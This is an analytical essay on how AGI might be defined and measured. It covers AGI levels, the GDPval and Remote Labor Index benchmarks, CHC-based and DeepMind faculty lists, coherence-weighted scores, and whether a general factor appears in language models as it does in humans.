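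From Level 2 upwards, the reference humans are people who have the relevant skill. A system's English writing, for example, is compared only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English, so it gets no credit for beating people who never learned the language. But the reference for Level 1 is an unskilled human. A program that translates Korean badly could therefore be above Level 1 and still very far from Level 2, and the scale has no level in between.

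The scale rates breadth and depth separately. Deep Blue plays chess better than nearly everyone but does nothing else, while the ChatGPT of 2023 did many things, mostly not very well. The scale puts them in different places without having to rank one above the other. Morris and colleagues measure autonomy on another scale, which runs from a person doing everything to an AI acting alone. A highly capable system could therefore be AGI under their definition even if it remained a tool that people fully control, though apparently not under OpenAI's charter.

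The scale is less useful for finding a missing faculty. If 40 of a test's 1,000 tasks required remembering something from last week, a system with no lasting memory could still pass the other 960, or 96% of the total, at the median level. Morris and colleagues mention a 90% pass mark as a possible rule, under which this system would count as a Competent AGI. They do consider learning new skills essential to generality, but they leave open whether a system must pass any particular task.

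They also give two conflicting standards for when a system fails. They expect the pass mark to be very high but probably below 100%, because people don't do everything well either. But they also write that finding tasks that people can typically do and a system can't is enough to show that the system is not AGI at some level. The system with amnesia would pass the first standard but fail the second.

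### Two tests of paid work

Two benchmarks from 2025 compare AI systems with professionals on paid work: OpenAI's GDPval and the Remote Labor Index (RLI), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. Their results were very different for the same generation of models.

Florian Brand and Greg Burnham of the research institute Epoch AI compare the two in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026). OpenAI began with the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP and picked 44 occupations in which people do much of their work on a computer. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all, which take a professional seven hours on average. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer must prepare a quote for a client from a spreadsheet of prices, following World Health Organization standards. Other experts compare the AI's work with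 a human professional's and choose the better one or call it a tie.

The RLI uses 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already done for clients. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 freelancers through the platform Upwork and bought samples of their past work. These freelancers had worked an average of 2,341 hours on Upwork. The projects include 3D animation, architecture, video, audio and data analysis. They took the freelancers an average of 28.9 hours, with a median of 11.5, and their average price was about $633. The AI receives the client's brief and files. Three evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's, and the majority decides. The share of projects that pass is the *automation rate*.

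Mazeika and colleagues describe the early GDPval results as near human parity on some tasks, such as writing, web search and administration. On their own benchmark, the best system, an agent called Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, and GPT-5 had a rate of 1.7%.

The contrast is even clearer for GPT-5.2. Brand and Burnham report that by February 2026 its Pro version had won or tied on 74% of GDPval tasks, and the standard version had done so on 71% at very high effort. On the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page, GPT-5.2 scores 2.5% at medium effort. The settings differ, but more effort alone is unlikely to close a gap of about 70 percentage points.

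Brand and Burnham attribute the gap between GDPval and RLI scores partly to project length, since RLI projects take people about four times as long. Other evidence makes this doubtful. In APEX-Agents, another benchmark they review, tasks in banking, consulting and law take only two hours on average, yet the best score was 30%, far below GDPval's. The comparison is imperfect because APEX-Agents uses tasks refined to be hard for AI and grades answers against a checklist. But the Center for AI Safety later found that, within the RLI, models did not do worse on projects that had taken people longer.

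The type of work probably explains more. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, usually delivered as a document or spreadsheet. RLI evaluators must be able to judge the product by looking or listening, so the benchmark leans towards multimedia. Brand and Burnham note that AI models are generally weaker at multimedia than at text. However, Mazeika and colleagues found that the few projects on which models matched freelancers were mostly audio and image work, such as sound effects and logos, along with some report writing and data retrieval. Failures included a house that changed appearance from one view to the next and an eight-second video for a client who wanted eight minutes. Evaluators rated 45.6% of the AI deliverables as poor quality and 35.7% as incomplete. Mazeika and colleagues say many of the failures occurred because models couldn't check and correct their own work, especially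 in architecture, game development and other projects that require inspecting something visual and interactive. A written report or spreadsheet needs much less checking of that kind.

The test conditions mattered too. In the early RLI runs, according to Brand and Burnham, models had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. Some ran on the Linux operating system, which doesn't support Photoshop. Some used a separate video generator that had difficulty rendering text. The freelancers had taken as long as they needed and used their own tools.

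In mid-2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported scores of 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The previous best was 4.17%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* and the newsletter Import AI (2026) gave 16.1% for Fable 5.

Part of this increase probably comes from better conditions. The Center for AI Safety now allows 24 hours per project, supplies over 30 professional applications, and has a second AI criticize the work until it accepts the result or the money runs out. The budget has risen from $30 per project to $50, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5. But the models themselves have clearly improved. Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% even though it had more time and software than the earliest models, and the three newest models score very differently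 under nearly the same conditions.

The choice of judge can change a score as much as a new model does. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it agreed with human evaluators about older models. The automated judge then gave GPT-5.5 17.9%, nearly three times the human evaluators' figure. In one project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a bathroom, made with an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and AI judges are bad at operating the necessary software.

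High agreement can make human evaluators seem more reliable than they are. Mazeika and colleagues report that their evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but nearly every project failed, and evaluators who rejected every project without looking would agree 100% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the AI's work becomes more complex.

The 74% GDPval figure from February 2026 may well be out of date. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, a newsletter item, reports that the model scored 1861 on GDPval-AA v2, a version run by the company Artificial Analysis. However, that score is an Elo rating, which ranks models against each other, so it doesn't measure how often the model would beat a professional.

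A score of 74% means that the model's work was at least as good as one professional's on 74% of the tasks, not that the model is at the 74th percentile of professionals. A second professional of equal skill, given the same tasks, would win about half the time if there were no ties. So a score of around 50% on GDPval might already be human-level, and a competent freelancer would presumably score below 100% on the RLI.

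The scores also don't show what share of jobs AI could take over. Both benchmarks supply clear instructions and all the necessary files, and the AI never has to ask what the client really wants. The RLI excludes tutoring, teamwork and physical labour. Brand and Burnham conclude that a high score on either benchmark would mean that people would work differently, with more delegating and checking, but not that AI could do their whole jobs.

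### Should most people be able to pass?

People disagree widely about which humans "human-level" refers to. Commenters in *Taboo human level intelligence*, an online discussion, took it to mean the median person, the average person, or anywhere from the 10th percentile to the 100th. The heads of AI companies differ too. *Evolving definitions of powerful AI* quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI, who in 2025 described AGI as working "at human level, in many fields". Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers the term "powerful AI" and defines it as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, a standard almost no human would meet.

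Some writers think a definition of AGI is absurd if the average person wouldn't meet it, because people are our standard example of general intelligence. They also consider the stricter definitions misleading. "Anything a human can do" sounds like ordinary ability, but it requires an AI to match Einstein, the best novelist and the best chess player, since each of them is human. Commentators can then describe AGI as human-level and call it distant because today's models fall short of something no individual has ever achieved. These writers worry that this hides how quickly AI is improving.

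Their opponents answer that AGI matters mostly because it could do work that most people can't, such as scientific research. They add that the public has read for years that AGI might transform the world or destroy it, so if we apply the term to a machine with the abilities of an average adult, readers will think it is the machine they were warned about. The first group replies that those warnings were mostly about superintelligence, which already has its own name.

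The history doesn't fully support either side. In 1997 Gubrud warned about AGI by that name, but much of the danger he described came from replacing soldiers and workers who get tired and refuse orders, and a machine would not need exceptional intelligence to replace them.

I would not expect one reference human to suit both purposes, and the disagreement becomes smaller once we say which property we are testing.

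A standard that most people fail is a bad test of generality, because it excludes the people whose breadth gave us the idea. It can still be a good test of ability in a particular job. Most people would fail as architects, but it is sensible to require a machine that designs buildings to be as good as an architect.

A definition that combines many jobs can set a standard no person has met, even if it requires only average ability in each job. A machine that matched the median architect, the median tax lawyer and the median composer would have done something no person has. Competent AGI could set such a standard if its list of tasks included many specialized skills. Mazeika and colleagues explicitly do something similar, describing the remote economy as an aggregate of many human specialisms. This kind of standard describes the abilities of a workforce, so a system could fall well short of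 it and still be more versatile than any individual worker.

One proposed compromise is to compare the machine with a median person who has had a month's training in the task. Most people in the world don't know the rules of chess, but they could learn to play a passable game in a month, so an AGI should be able to play one too. This standard doesn't require genius, but it stops the machine from getting credit for outperforming people at tasks they have never tried. A month is far too short to learn architecture, so the standard would be low for the professions. It would also be fair to give the machine a month of training, but that would help little if the machine couldn't retain what it learned.

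## What would a cognitively complete system have, and can that be tested?

A person who plays chess badly can improve with practice, but a machine that can't retain what it learns will play its thousandth game no better than its first. The machine lacks a faculty, so it isn't cognitively complete, and we could easily miss this if we looked only at how well it does on a list of jobs.

A system can also have every faculty without being proportionally complete. For example, a system that solved research problems in physics but needed forty repetitions to learn a colleague's name would have a memory, but one badly out of proportion to its reasoning.

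To test for either problem, we need a list of faculties and a way of measuring each one. Two groups have each proposed a list of ten faculties. A large team led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety published theirs in October 2025 and used it to score two OpenAI models. Google DeepMind published a different list in March 2026, with a more careful testing procedure but no scores.

### The Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory

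*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of "a well-educated adult". Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory of human intelligence. Kevin McGrew, who has done much of the recent work on the theory, co-wrote the paper.

CHC theory is based on the scores of people who took many mental tests. Suppose people who do well on a vocabulary test also tend to do well on general knowledge questions, but are not much better than others at rotating shapes in their heads. Then vocabulary and general knowledge probably rely on a common ability that rotating shapes does not require. Psychologists use a statistical method called factor analysis to find such groups of tests, and CHC theory combines over a century of these analyses.

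The theory arranges abilities in levels. The lowest level contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as finding a path through a maze by eye. The next contains broad abilities, such as reasoning about new problems. The top level is a general factor, which reflects the tendency of people who do well on one kind of test to do well on others. Almost all the major intelligence tests that psychologists give to individuals now follow the theory, explicitly or implicitly. Some psychologists criticize it, and Hendrycks and colleagues cite some of these critics.

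### The scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5

Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the broad abilities into ten domains and gave each a maximum of 10 points, so a total of 100% means AGI. They chose equal weights because they didn't want to assume that the abilities that matter most in people also matter most in machines.

| Domain | Example of a test | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Explain what a positive externality is | 8 | 9 |
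| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind a pattern of shapes | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Answer questions about a film just watched | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Name a person introduced two days ago | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
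| Visual processing | Decide which flat shape folds into a given cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech; repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Pick the larger of two numbers quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

The framework describes tasks and lets testers use the best available test of each. A model gets full marks for science if it earns the top grade in two subjects on the Advanced Placement exams that American secondary-school students take. For working memory, testers may show the model a three-hour film and ask about something the film never mentions, to see whether it recognizes that the question has no answer. For adaptation, a small part of on-the-spot reasoning, the model sorts cards by a rule that it must infer from being told "right" or "wrong", and the rule changes without warning.

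A score of zero doesn't always mean that a faculty is missing. Hendrycks and colleagues test induction with Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles in which the test-taker works out the missing piece of a pattern. A result below the human median earns no points, one from the median to the 90th percentile earns half marks, and anything higher earns full marks. Half of all people would therefore score zero for induction, and nine in ten would lose some points. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% represents someone who has mastered everything tested, rather than anyone with a degree. So the reference human is much more able than "a well-educated adult" suggests.

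The zeros for long-term memory storage come closer to showing that something is missing. In one test, the AI meets several fictional people, each with a job and a hobby. After 48 hours' worth of other experiences, a tester asks it which person is the botanist. Other tests ask it to recall the plot of a 3,000-word story, reproduce a limerick, or apply a cipher it has learned by name. A user who asked for Oxford commas should still get them a week later without asking again. The final questions come in a new session with external tools switched off, so the AI can't reread the earlier conversation.

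GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero on every part of this domain. Hendrycks and colleagues call the result "amnesia", because the AI has to relearn the context every time someone uses it. Hassabis said in a February 2026 speech that this happens because developers train models and then release them "kind of frozen" (Observer, *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs*, 2026).

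These scores are now old, and in August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues' project page still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. On 10 September, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reviewed the evidence on GPT-6 Astra and found that nobody had directly tested it on some of the proposed dimensions of general intelligence. At least one of GPT-5's zeros, for adaptation, probably doesn't apply to the newest models. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the adaptation test as related to ARC-AGI-3, on which Astra scored 62.7% under the organizers' standard conditions. But ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test whether a model remembers something two days later in a new session.

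### Google DeepMind's framework

Burnell and colleagues drew on a wider range of research than test scores, including laboratory experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients. Eight of their ten faculties are basic:

- perception;
- generation, which covers producing speech, text and actions;
- attention;
- learning;
- memory;
- reasoning;
- metacognition, or knowing about and controlling one's own thinking;
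- executive functions, such as planning, holding back an impulse and switching to a different approach.

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, require several of the basic faculties at once.

They require all ten faculties because they expect that a system with a serious weakness in any of them would be unable to do some real-world tasks that most people can do. For example, a system that couldn't plan would probably struggle with long projects. They acknowledge that researchers still need to test how closely each faculty relates to real-world performance.

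Their protocol starts with a broad set of tasks, each aimed at a particular ability. Developers should not be able to see the tasks in advance, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results. The tasks should also vary in format, because a person or machine may do well on one type of question for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested.

Next, a large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools, which provides the percentages for the system's profile. Burnell and colleagues describe several possible results rather than combining the percentages into a total. A system below the median in even one faculty would probably struggle in some real situations. One above the median in all ten would probably do well in many. A system at the 99th percentile in all ten could match almost anyone in the sample, but Burnell and colleagues would still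 want to examine it further, because no sample is likely to include the full range of human ability.

Each score should also come with an estimate of its uncertainty, because a task meant for one faculty may partly test another, and the same model can get very different results when it repeats a task.

The profiles in the paper are of hypothetical systems, and Google DeepMind does not appear to have published one for a real model since. Burnell and colleagues thought existing tests were not good enough, particularly for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. In March 2026 they launched a competition on the data-science platform Kaggle, with $200,000 in prizes, for new tests of these four abilities and of executive functions. The results were due on 1 June.

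In November, Google DeepMind launched another benchmark on Kaggle, Humanity's First Exam, which has 544 prompts. It checks whether models get simple, everyday questions right every time (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). This could help with the problem of inconsistent results, and it is relevant to Hassabis's complaint that systems with great mathematical ability still get easy sums wrong. However, the benchmark doesn't produce a profile of the ten faculties.

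### The two lists compared

The lists cover much of the same ground but divide it differently.

| Hendrycks and colleagues | Closest match in Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|
| General knowledge | Part of memory |
| Reading and writing | Split between perception and generation |
| Mathematics | No faculty of its own; mathematical knowledge is part of memory |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Reasoning, executive functions and social cognition |
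| Working memory | No faculty of its own; overlaps with memory and attention |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning and memory |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Mostly memory |
| Visual processing | Mostly perception |
| Auditory processing | Perception and generation |
| Speed | Not a faculty, but worth measuring for all of them |
| No domain of its own | Attention |
| No domain of its own | Metacognition |

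The total score depends on how abilities are divided into domains. Three of Hendrycks's ten domains (general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics) are mostly things people learn at school. GPT-5 scored 29 out of 30 on these and 28 out of 70 on the other seven. If we merged the three into one "schooling" domain and weighted all eight domains equally, GPT-5's total would fall from 57% to 47%. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weightings could be reasonable.

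Metacognition is the most important addition in DeepMind's list, because a person who knows that she doesn't know something can look it up or ask for help. Hendrycks and colleagues test part of this by penalizing invented facts (both models scored 0 out of 4) and asking questions that have no answer, but they don't make metacognition a separate domain. They do include speed, which Burnell and colleagues leave off the DeepMind list because it depends on hardware and network connections as well as on thinking.

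Neither method can show how far a strong faculty exceeds the human range. A model outperforms 100% of the sample whether it does slightly better than the best person in it or a thousand times better. Likewise, GPT-5 can't score more than 10 points for mathematics. Both methods can find weaknesses, but they may make a very lopsided system look more balanced than it is.

### Penalizing imbalance

The total score can hide a serious weakness, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out. A system with perfect scores in nine domains and zero for long-term memory storage would total 90%, even though its amnesia would severely limit what it could do. They recommend publishing the score for each domain along with the total.

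Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes changing how the total is calculated, so that a strength can't fully make up for a weakness. He uses a family of averages:

$$\mathrm{AGI}_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score in domain $i$, $n$ is the number of domains, and $p$ controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. When $p$ is 1, this is the ordinary average. The formula is undefined at $p = 0$, so Fourati uses the geometric mean, which multiplies the $n$ scores and takes the $n$th root. At $p = -1$ it is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more.

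A system that scores 90 in one domain and 10 in another has an ordinary average of 50, a geometric mean of 30 and a harmonic mean of 18. A system that scores 50 in both domains gets 50 by all three methods. Fourati's final score, which he calls a measure of coherence, is the average of $\mathrm{AGI}_p$ over all values of $p$ from −1 to 1.

On this measure, GPT-4 falls from 27% to 7% and GPT-5 from 58% to 24% (the 58% is Fourati's figure, one point above the current total). The system with nine perfect scores and one zero would fall from 90% to a little under 40%, which seems a fairer description of a system with amnesia.

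But the measure is extremely sensitive near zero. GPT-5 could have earned one of the 10 points for memory storage by remembering the gist of a story for two days. That would have raised its ordinary average from 58% to 59%, but roughly doubled its coherence score, from 24% to about 49%. Fourati reports a similar effect when he raises the same domain to 30% in a simulation, and he takes it as a sign that fixing the weakest faculty matters most. That may be true, but the tests are too coarse for this formula to measure progress reliably, since passing a single test can double the score.

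A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth of full marks. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%, but using one thousandth would have given 31%. The choice has less effect on the final score, which would still be about 22% with a true zero.

Fourati supports his measure by comparing it with difficult reasoning benchmarks. Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10% on ARC-AGI-2, which is closer to the model's coherence score of 24% than to 58%. This is weak evidence, because the tests use different scales and a harder or easier benchmark would have matched a different average.

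Fourati also applies geometric means within each domain, which lowers GPT-5's hearing score from 60% to nearly zero. The model had recognized speech perfectly but scored nothing for rhythm, musical judgment or telling speech sounds apart. By this method, a lawyer who couldn't keep a beat would also score close to zero for hearing. Penalizing imbalance makes sense only if every ability on the list is essential, which becomes less likely as the list is divided more finely. Fourati agrees that no single number is enough and suggests reporting his score next to the ordinary average.

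### Tests designed for people

Psychologists developed most of these tests to compare people with one another. Someone who can hold many items in mind also tends to reason well, so a short memory test tells us something about a person's other abilities. We can't assume this about a machine. GPT-4 got full marks for remembering and rearranging short pieces of text but scored zero for on-the-spot reasoning. A language model can easily repeat a list of words that is still in its input, and its success tells us little about its other abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues make the same point about reasoning puzzles, which predict a person's other scores but may not predict a machine's.

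Factor analysis also can only find abilities in which people differ. If everyone remembered yesterday's conversations equally well, factor analysis of their scores would not reveal this ability, but a machine could still lack it. This problem affects DeepMind's list less, because studies of patients with brain damage can show what happens when someone loses a faculty that nearly everyone has.

A model can also score well on a test without having the ability being tested. Companies sometimes train models on questions very similar to those in a test, so Hendrycks and colleagues advise rephrasing the questions and checking whether the scores drop. They usually treat a good benchmark result as necessary, but not sufficient, to show that a model has a faculty.

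This objection is stronger for some tests than for others. Pattern puzzles matter mainly as a sign of a wider ability, so their value depends on a correlation that may not exist in machines. Asking an AI to name someone it met two days ago directly tests an ability we care about. If it can't, we don't need a theory of human intelligence to conclude that something is missing.

### Is a human list right for a machine?

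Burnell and colleagues think it likely that some aspects of human cognition are irrelevant to artificial systems, and that these systems will have abilities that people don't. Some can already generate images directly, which people can't. Burnell and colleagues define attention as focusing on some things rather than others, which a mind needs to do because its resources are limited. A system with different limits might not need to do this in the same way.

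In one case, the human list includes something humans can't do. Hendrycks and colleagues give 3 of the 10 points for vision to generating images and short videos, such as one of someone typing. A well-educated adult could draw or film the scene, but couldn't produce a video unaided. Two of GPT-5's four points for vision come from this category.

The opposite problem is that some people lack a faculty on the list. A judge who has been blind from birth would lose most of the 14 points for visual processing and visual working memory, and Fourati's measure would probably put her below 40% even if all her other scores were perfect. Nobody would conclude that she isn't generally intelligent. The doctor with amnesia differs because so much of her work depends on remembering her patients. Burnell and colleagues partly allow for cases like the judge's by saying that a system may not need every kind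 of perception to behave intelligently.

One reply is that a list of human faculties is right by definition if we are asking whether a machine can do everything a human mind can. Hassabis asks this about humans as a species, so a blind judge doesn't count against the list. But if we want to know how wide a range of problems a system can handle, a missing faculty matters only if it stops the system from solving some of them. In that case, the list can suggest where to look for failures, but we would still have to test whether they occur.

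### Do tools count as having the faculty?

An AI may be able to make up for a missing faculty with a tool. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they create an illusion of generality. Developers can compensate for a lack of long-term memory by putting months of documents into the model's context window, the text it can take in at once. This takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and doesn't scale to tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. Developers can also connect the model to a search engine to look up facts it can't reliably recall, but this is a poor substitute for a memory that changes with experience.

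Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools. They point out that companies often don't reveal how their products work, so outsiders may not be able to separate the model from its harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. Even if they could, a score for the model alone wouldn't describe the product people use. The brain also has parts with different functions, and we don't test them separately before deciding whether a person is intelligent.

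They accept that this approach has awkward results. It can seem to imply that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. If a system searches the internet during a history test, the test measures how well it searches and not what it remembers. They want testers to decide case by case which tools to allow, and to give people the same tools.

The two approaches are closer than they first appear. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a long-term memory might be a separate module that continually adjusts the model's weights, the numbers set during training. So they object to added parts only when those parts imitate a faculty without doing everything it does.

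I think a tool should count where it does the same work, and we can test whether it does. A customer-service AI might write notes after each conversation and read them before the next. With its notes switched off, it would score zero for memory storage, like GPT-5. With them on, it could probably recall an address, follow a named procedure and remember to use Oxford commas. That would be enough for many jobs, and a company deciding whether to use the AI should test it with the notes on. But written notes would help it much less with recognizing a caller's voice, or with getting better at calming angry customers as a person does with practice.

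## Do the three properties arrive together?

A customer-service AI that needs notes to retain information about yesterday's callers may still have more knowledge of law and chemistry than any of those callers. Generality, human-level ability and proportional cognitive completeness can therefore occur separately, but this doesn't show that they usually do. Different properties can still be correlated, as height and weight are.

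### Four invented systems

Suppose we score six faculties so that the reference adult gets 1 in each. The scores below are invented, and so are the simple rules for judging the three properties from them.

| | Child-like system | Specialist | Jagged system | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 0.4 | 0 | 2.0 | 1 |
| Language | 0.4 | 0 | 1.6 | 1 |
| Reasoning | 0.4 | 0 | 1.8 | 1 |
| Perception | 0.4 | 6.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
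| Long-term memory | 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Planning | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Generality (share of faculties at 0.3 or more) | 100% | 17% | 83% | 100% |
| Human level (mean score, at least 1 to pass) | 0.40 | 1.08 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| Mean with every score capped at 1 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Proportion (lowest score divided by median) | 1.00 | undefined | 0.08 | 1.00 |

The generality rule is a rough measure of generality, which is the range of problems a system can handle. A system whose faculties are all equally strong scores 1 on the proportion rule, and a system with one very weak faculty scores close to 0.

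The child-like system is completely general and perfectly proportional but far below human level. The jagged system has five of the six faculties at a useful strength and a higher mean than the adult, but its memory is only 8% as strong as its median faculty. The specialist does one thing superbly and nothing else at all, yet its mean of 1.08 passes as human-level. (Its proportion is undefined because its median is zero, but a system with five missing faculties should fail any sensible version of the test.)

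Capping each score at 1 stops strengths from making up for weaknesses. The specialist drops to 0.17 and the jagged system to 0.80, so neither is human-level. However, a capped mean can only reach 1 if every score does, so under this rule a human-level system must have every faculty by definition. Its faculties can still be uneven, because the cap ignores how far any score exceeds 1.

Some published definitions of generality also combine breadth with level of performance. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) defines a model's generality as its expected performance across a range of tasks, each scored from 0 to 1. A model that scores 0.5 on every task would then be as general as one that scores 1 on half the tasks and 0 on the rest. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) separates breadth from level by accounting for the difficulty of each task. On its measure, two systems with the same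 average performance can differ in generality, and two systems can be equally general even if one handles much harder tasks.

The table proves that the three properties are logically separable, because even an invented counterexample shows that one property doesn't imply another. But it can't show how real systems develop. Similarly, we could describe a person whose left arm is three times as long as the right, but we would learn nothing from the description about how arms grow.

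### Why human abilities go together

People who are strong in one mental ability tend to be strong in others. The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed this in 1904, and researchers have since found it in many populations. The general factor at the top of CHC theory, usually called *g*, typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores, according to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*.

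Psychologists agree about the correlations but not about their cause. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) compares three explanations.

The first is that *g* is a real property of the brain, such as processing speed, that affects performance on every test, much as the temperature of a room gives a dozen thermometers similar readings. But after a century of research, psychologists still don't agree on what this common cause is.

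The second explanation, sampling, is that any two tests draw on some of the same basic processes, so their scores are bound to correlate. Someone who reads slowly will lose marks in both history and physics, even if the two subjects have nothing else in common. On this view, *g* is more like an economic index, which summarizes how companies are doing but doesn't cause their performance.

The third explanation, mutualism, is that abilities help each other to grow. A child with a large vocabulary can follow more arguments, and following arguments teaches her more words. Van der Maas and colleagues borrow an equation from the study of animal populations:

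$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = a_i x_i\left(1-\frac{x_i}{K_i}\right) + a_i\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{M_{ij}\,x_i x_j}{K_i}$$

Here $x_i$ is the current level of ability $i$, $a_i$ is how fast it grows, $K_i$ is the limit it would reach on its own, and $M_{ij}$ is how much ability $j$ helps it. The first term describes growth that slows down near the limit, and the second adds the help from other abilities. Growth stops when each ability equals its own limit plus the help it receives:

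$$x_i = K_i + \sum_{j\neq i} M_{ij}\,x_j$$

Suppose two people have only two abilities, vocabulary and reasoning, and both values of $M$ are 0.5. Both have a limit of 4 for reasoning. If the first also has a limit of 4 for vocabulary, she ends up with 8 in each. If the second has a limit of 10 for vocabulary, he ends up with 16 for vocabulary and 12 for reasoning. His reasoning is better than hers only because his stronger vocabulary helped it more. His abilities are also more balanced than his limits, since his vocabulary limit is 2.5 times his reasoning limit but his vocabulary ends up only about 1.3 times his reasoning.

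In van der Maas and colleagues' simulations, people's limits for different abilities are unrelated, but their final abilities still correlate. The mutualism model can produce exactly the same pattern of correlations as a model with a single common cause, so test scores from a single point in time can't distinguish the two. Following people over time helps. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development* tested 785 people aged 14 to 25, and 566 of them again about a year and a half later. Those with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who reasoned better gained more vocabulary. The mutualism model fitted these changes better than a common cause did. But a study of two abilities over eighteen months can't settle the question for all of human development, and more than one of the explanations may be right.

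None of these explanations gives us much reason to expect the same balance in a machine. If human abilities share a cause in the brain, a machine may not have that cause. If they support each other during childhood, a machine, which has no childhood, may develop differently. Even in people, the abilities are less closely linked once they have developed, which is why the doctor with amnesia could keep her medical knowledge.

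### A general factor in language models

Language models may have a general factor of their own. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) treats models like people taking a set of mental tests. Krakauer collected published scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to models from December 2025. More than half of the scores are missing, mostly because early models were never tested on the newer benchmarks and recent models are no longer tested on the old ones.

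His method, principal component analysis, first puts all the benchmarks on a common scale. It then looks for the weighted combination of scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between models. Krakauer calls this combination G. A second component captures as much as possible of what remains, and so on. The size of each component is a number called an eigenvalue, $\lambda$, and G's share of the variation is

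$$\rho_1 = \frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \dots + \lambda_K}$$

where $K$ is the number of benchmarks. With five unrelated benchmarks, each component would account for about 20%. If plotting the models' scores on any two benchmarks against each other always gave a perfectly straight rising line, G would account for all of it.

Krakauer's five main benchmarks test general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science. For the 19 models with scores on all five, G accounts for 90%. This is well above the human figure, but much of it reflects when the models were released. Models from 2023 are worse at nearly everything than models from 2025, which makes any two abilities look related. To correct for this, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and measured how far each model was above or below it. G's share fell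 to 77%, but every pair of benchmarks was still positively correlated. So a model that is unusually good at science for its release date tends to be good at programming for its release date too.

Krakauer also analysed each period of development separately, using four of the five benchmarks:

| Period | Number of models | G's share |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
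| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

He interprets this as a rise and fall. In the second period, every company was training larger models on more data, so all abilities improved together. Companies then began to specialize, for example in models that reason at length before answering, and abilities became less closely linked.

The fall is less certain than the title suggests. Four models are too few to test the 64% statistically, as Krakauer acknowledges, and he found no statistically reliable second factor in any of the groups he could test. He relies more on the earlier drop, from 92% to 77% across all five benchmarks, and argues that release dates can't explain it because there is almost no trend over time within a six-month period. But the period with the higher figure lasted thirteen months, and scores in competition mathematics were rising by about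 34 points a year. Ceilings on the tests could also have contributed, because once most models score around 90%, the differences between them are small and partly noise, which weakens the correlations.

Krakauer also reports trade-offs between abilities. When he subtracts G from the scores, 7 of the 10 correlations between benchmarks become negative, with an average of −0.24. He concludes that models gain one ability at the expense of another. However, the subtraction produces most of this average. The five benchmarks count almost equally towards G, so each model's five remaining scores must add up to nearly zero. Five quantities that always add up to zero and vary by similar amounts have an average correlation of about −0.25, whatever the models are like. Some pairs of benchmarks are still positively correlated after the subtraction, including competition mathematics with advanced science,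 and school arithmetic with programming. This suggests that models have different relative strengths, but not that improving one ability makes another worse.

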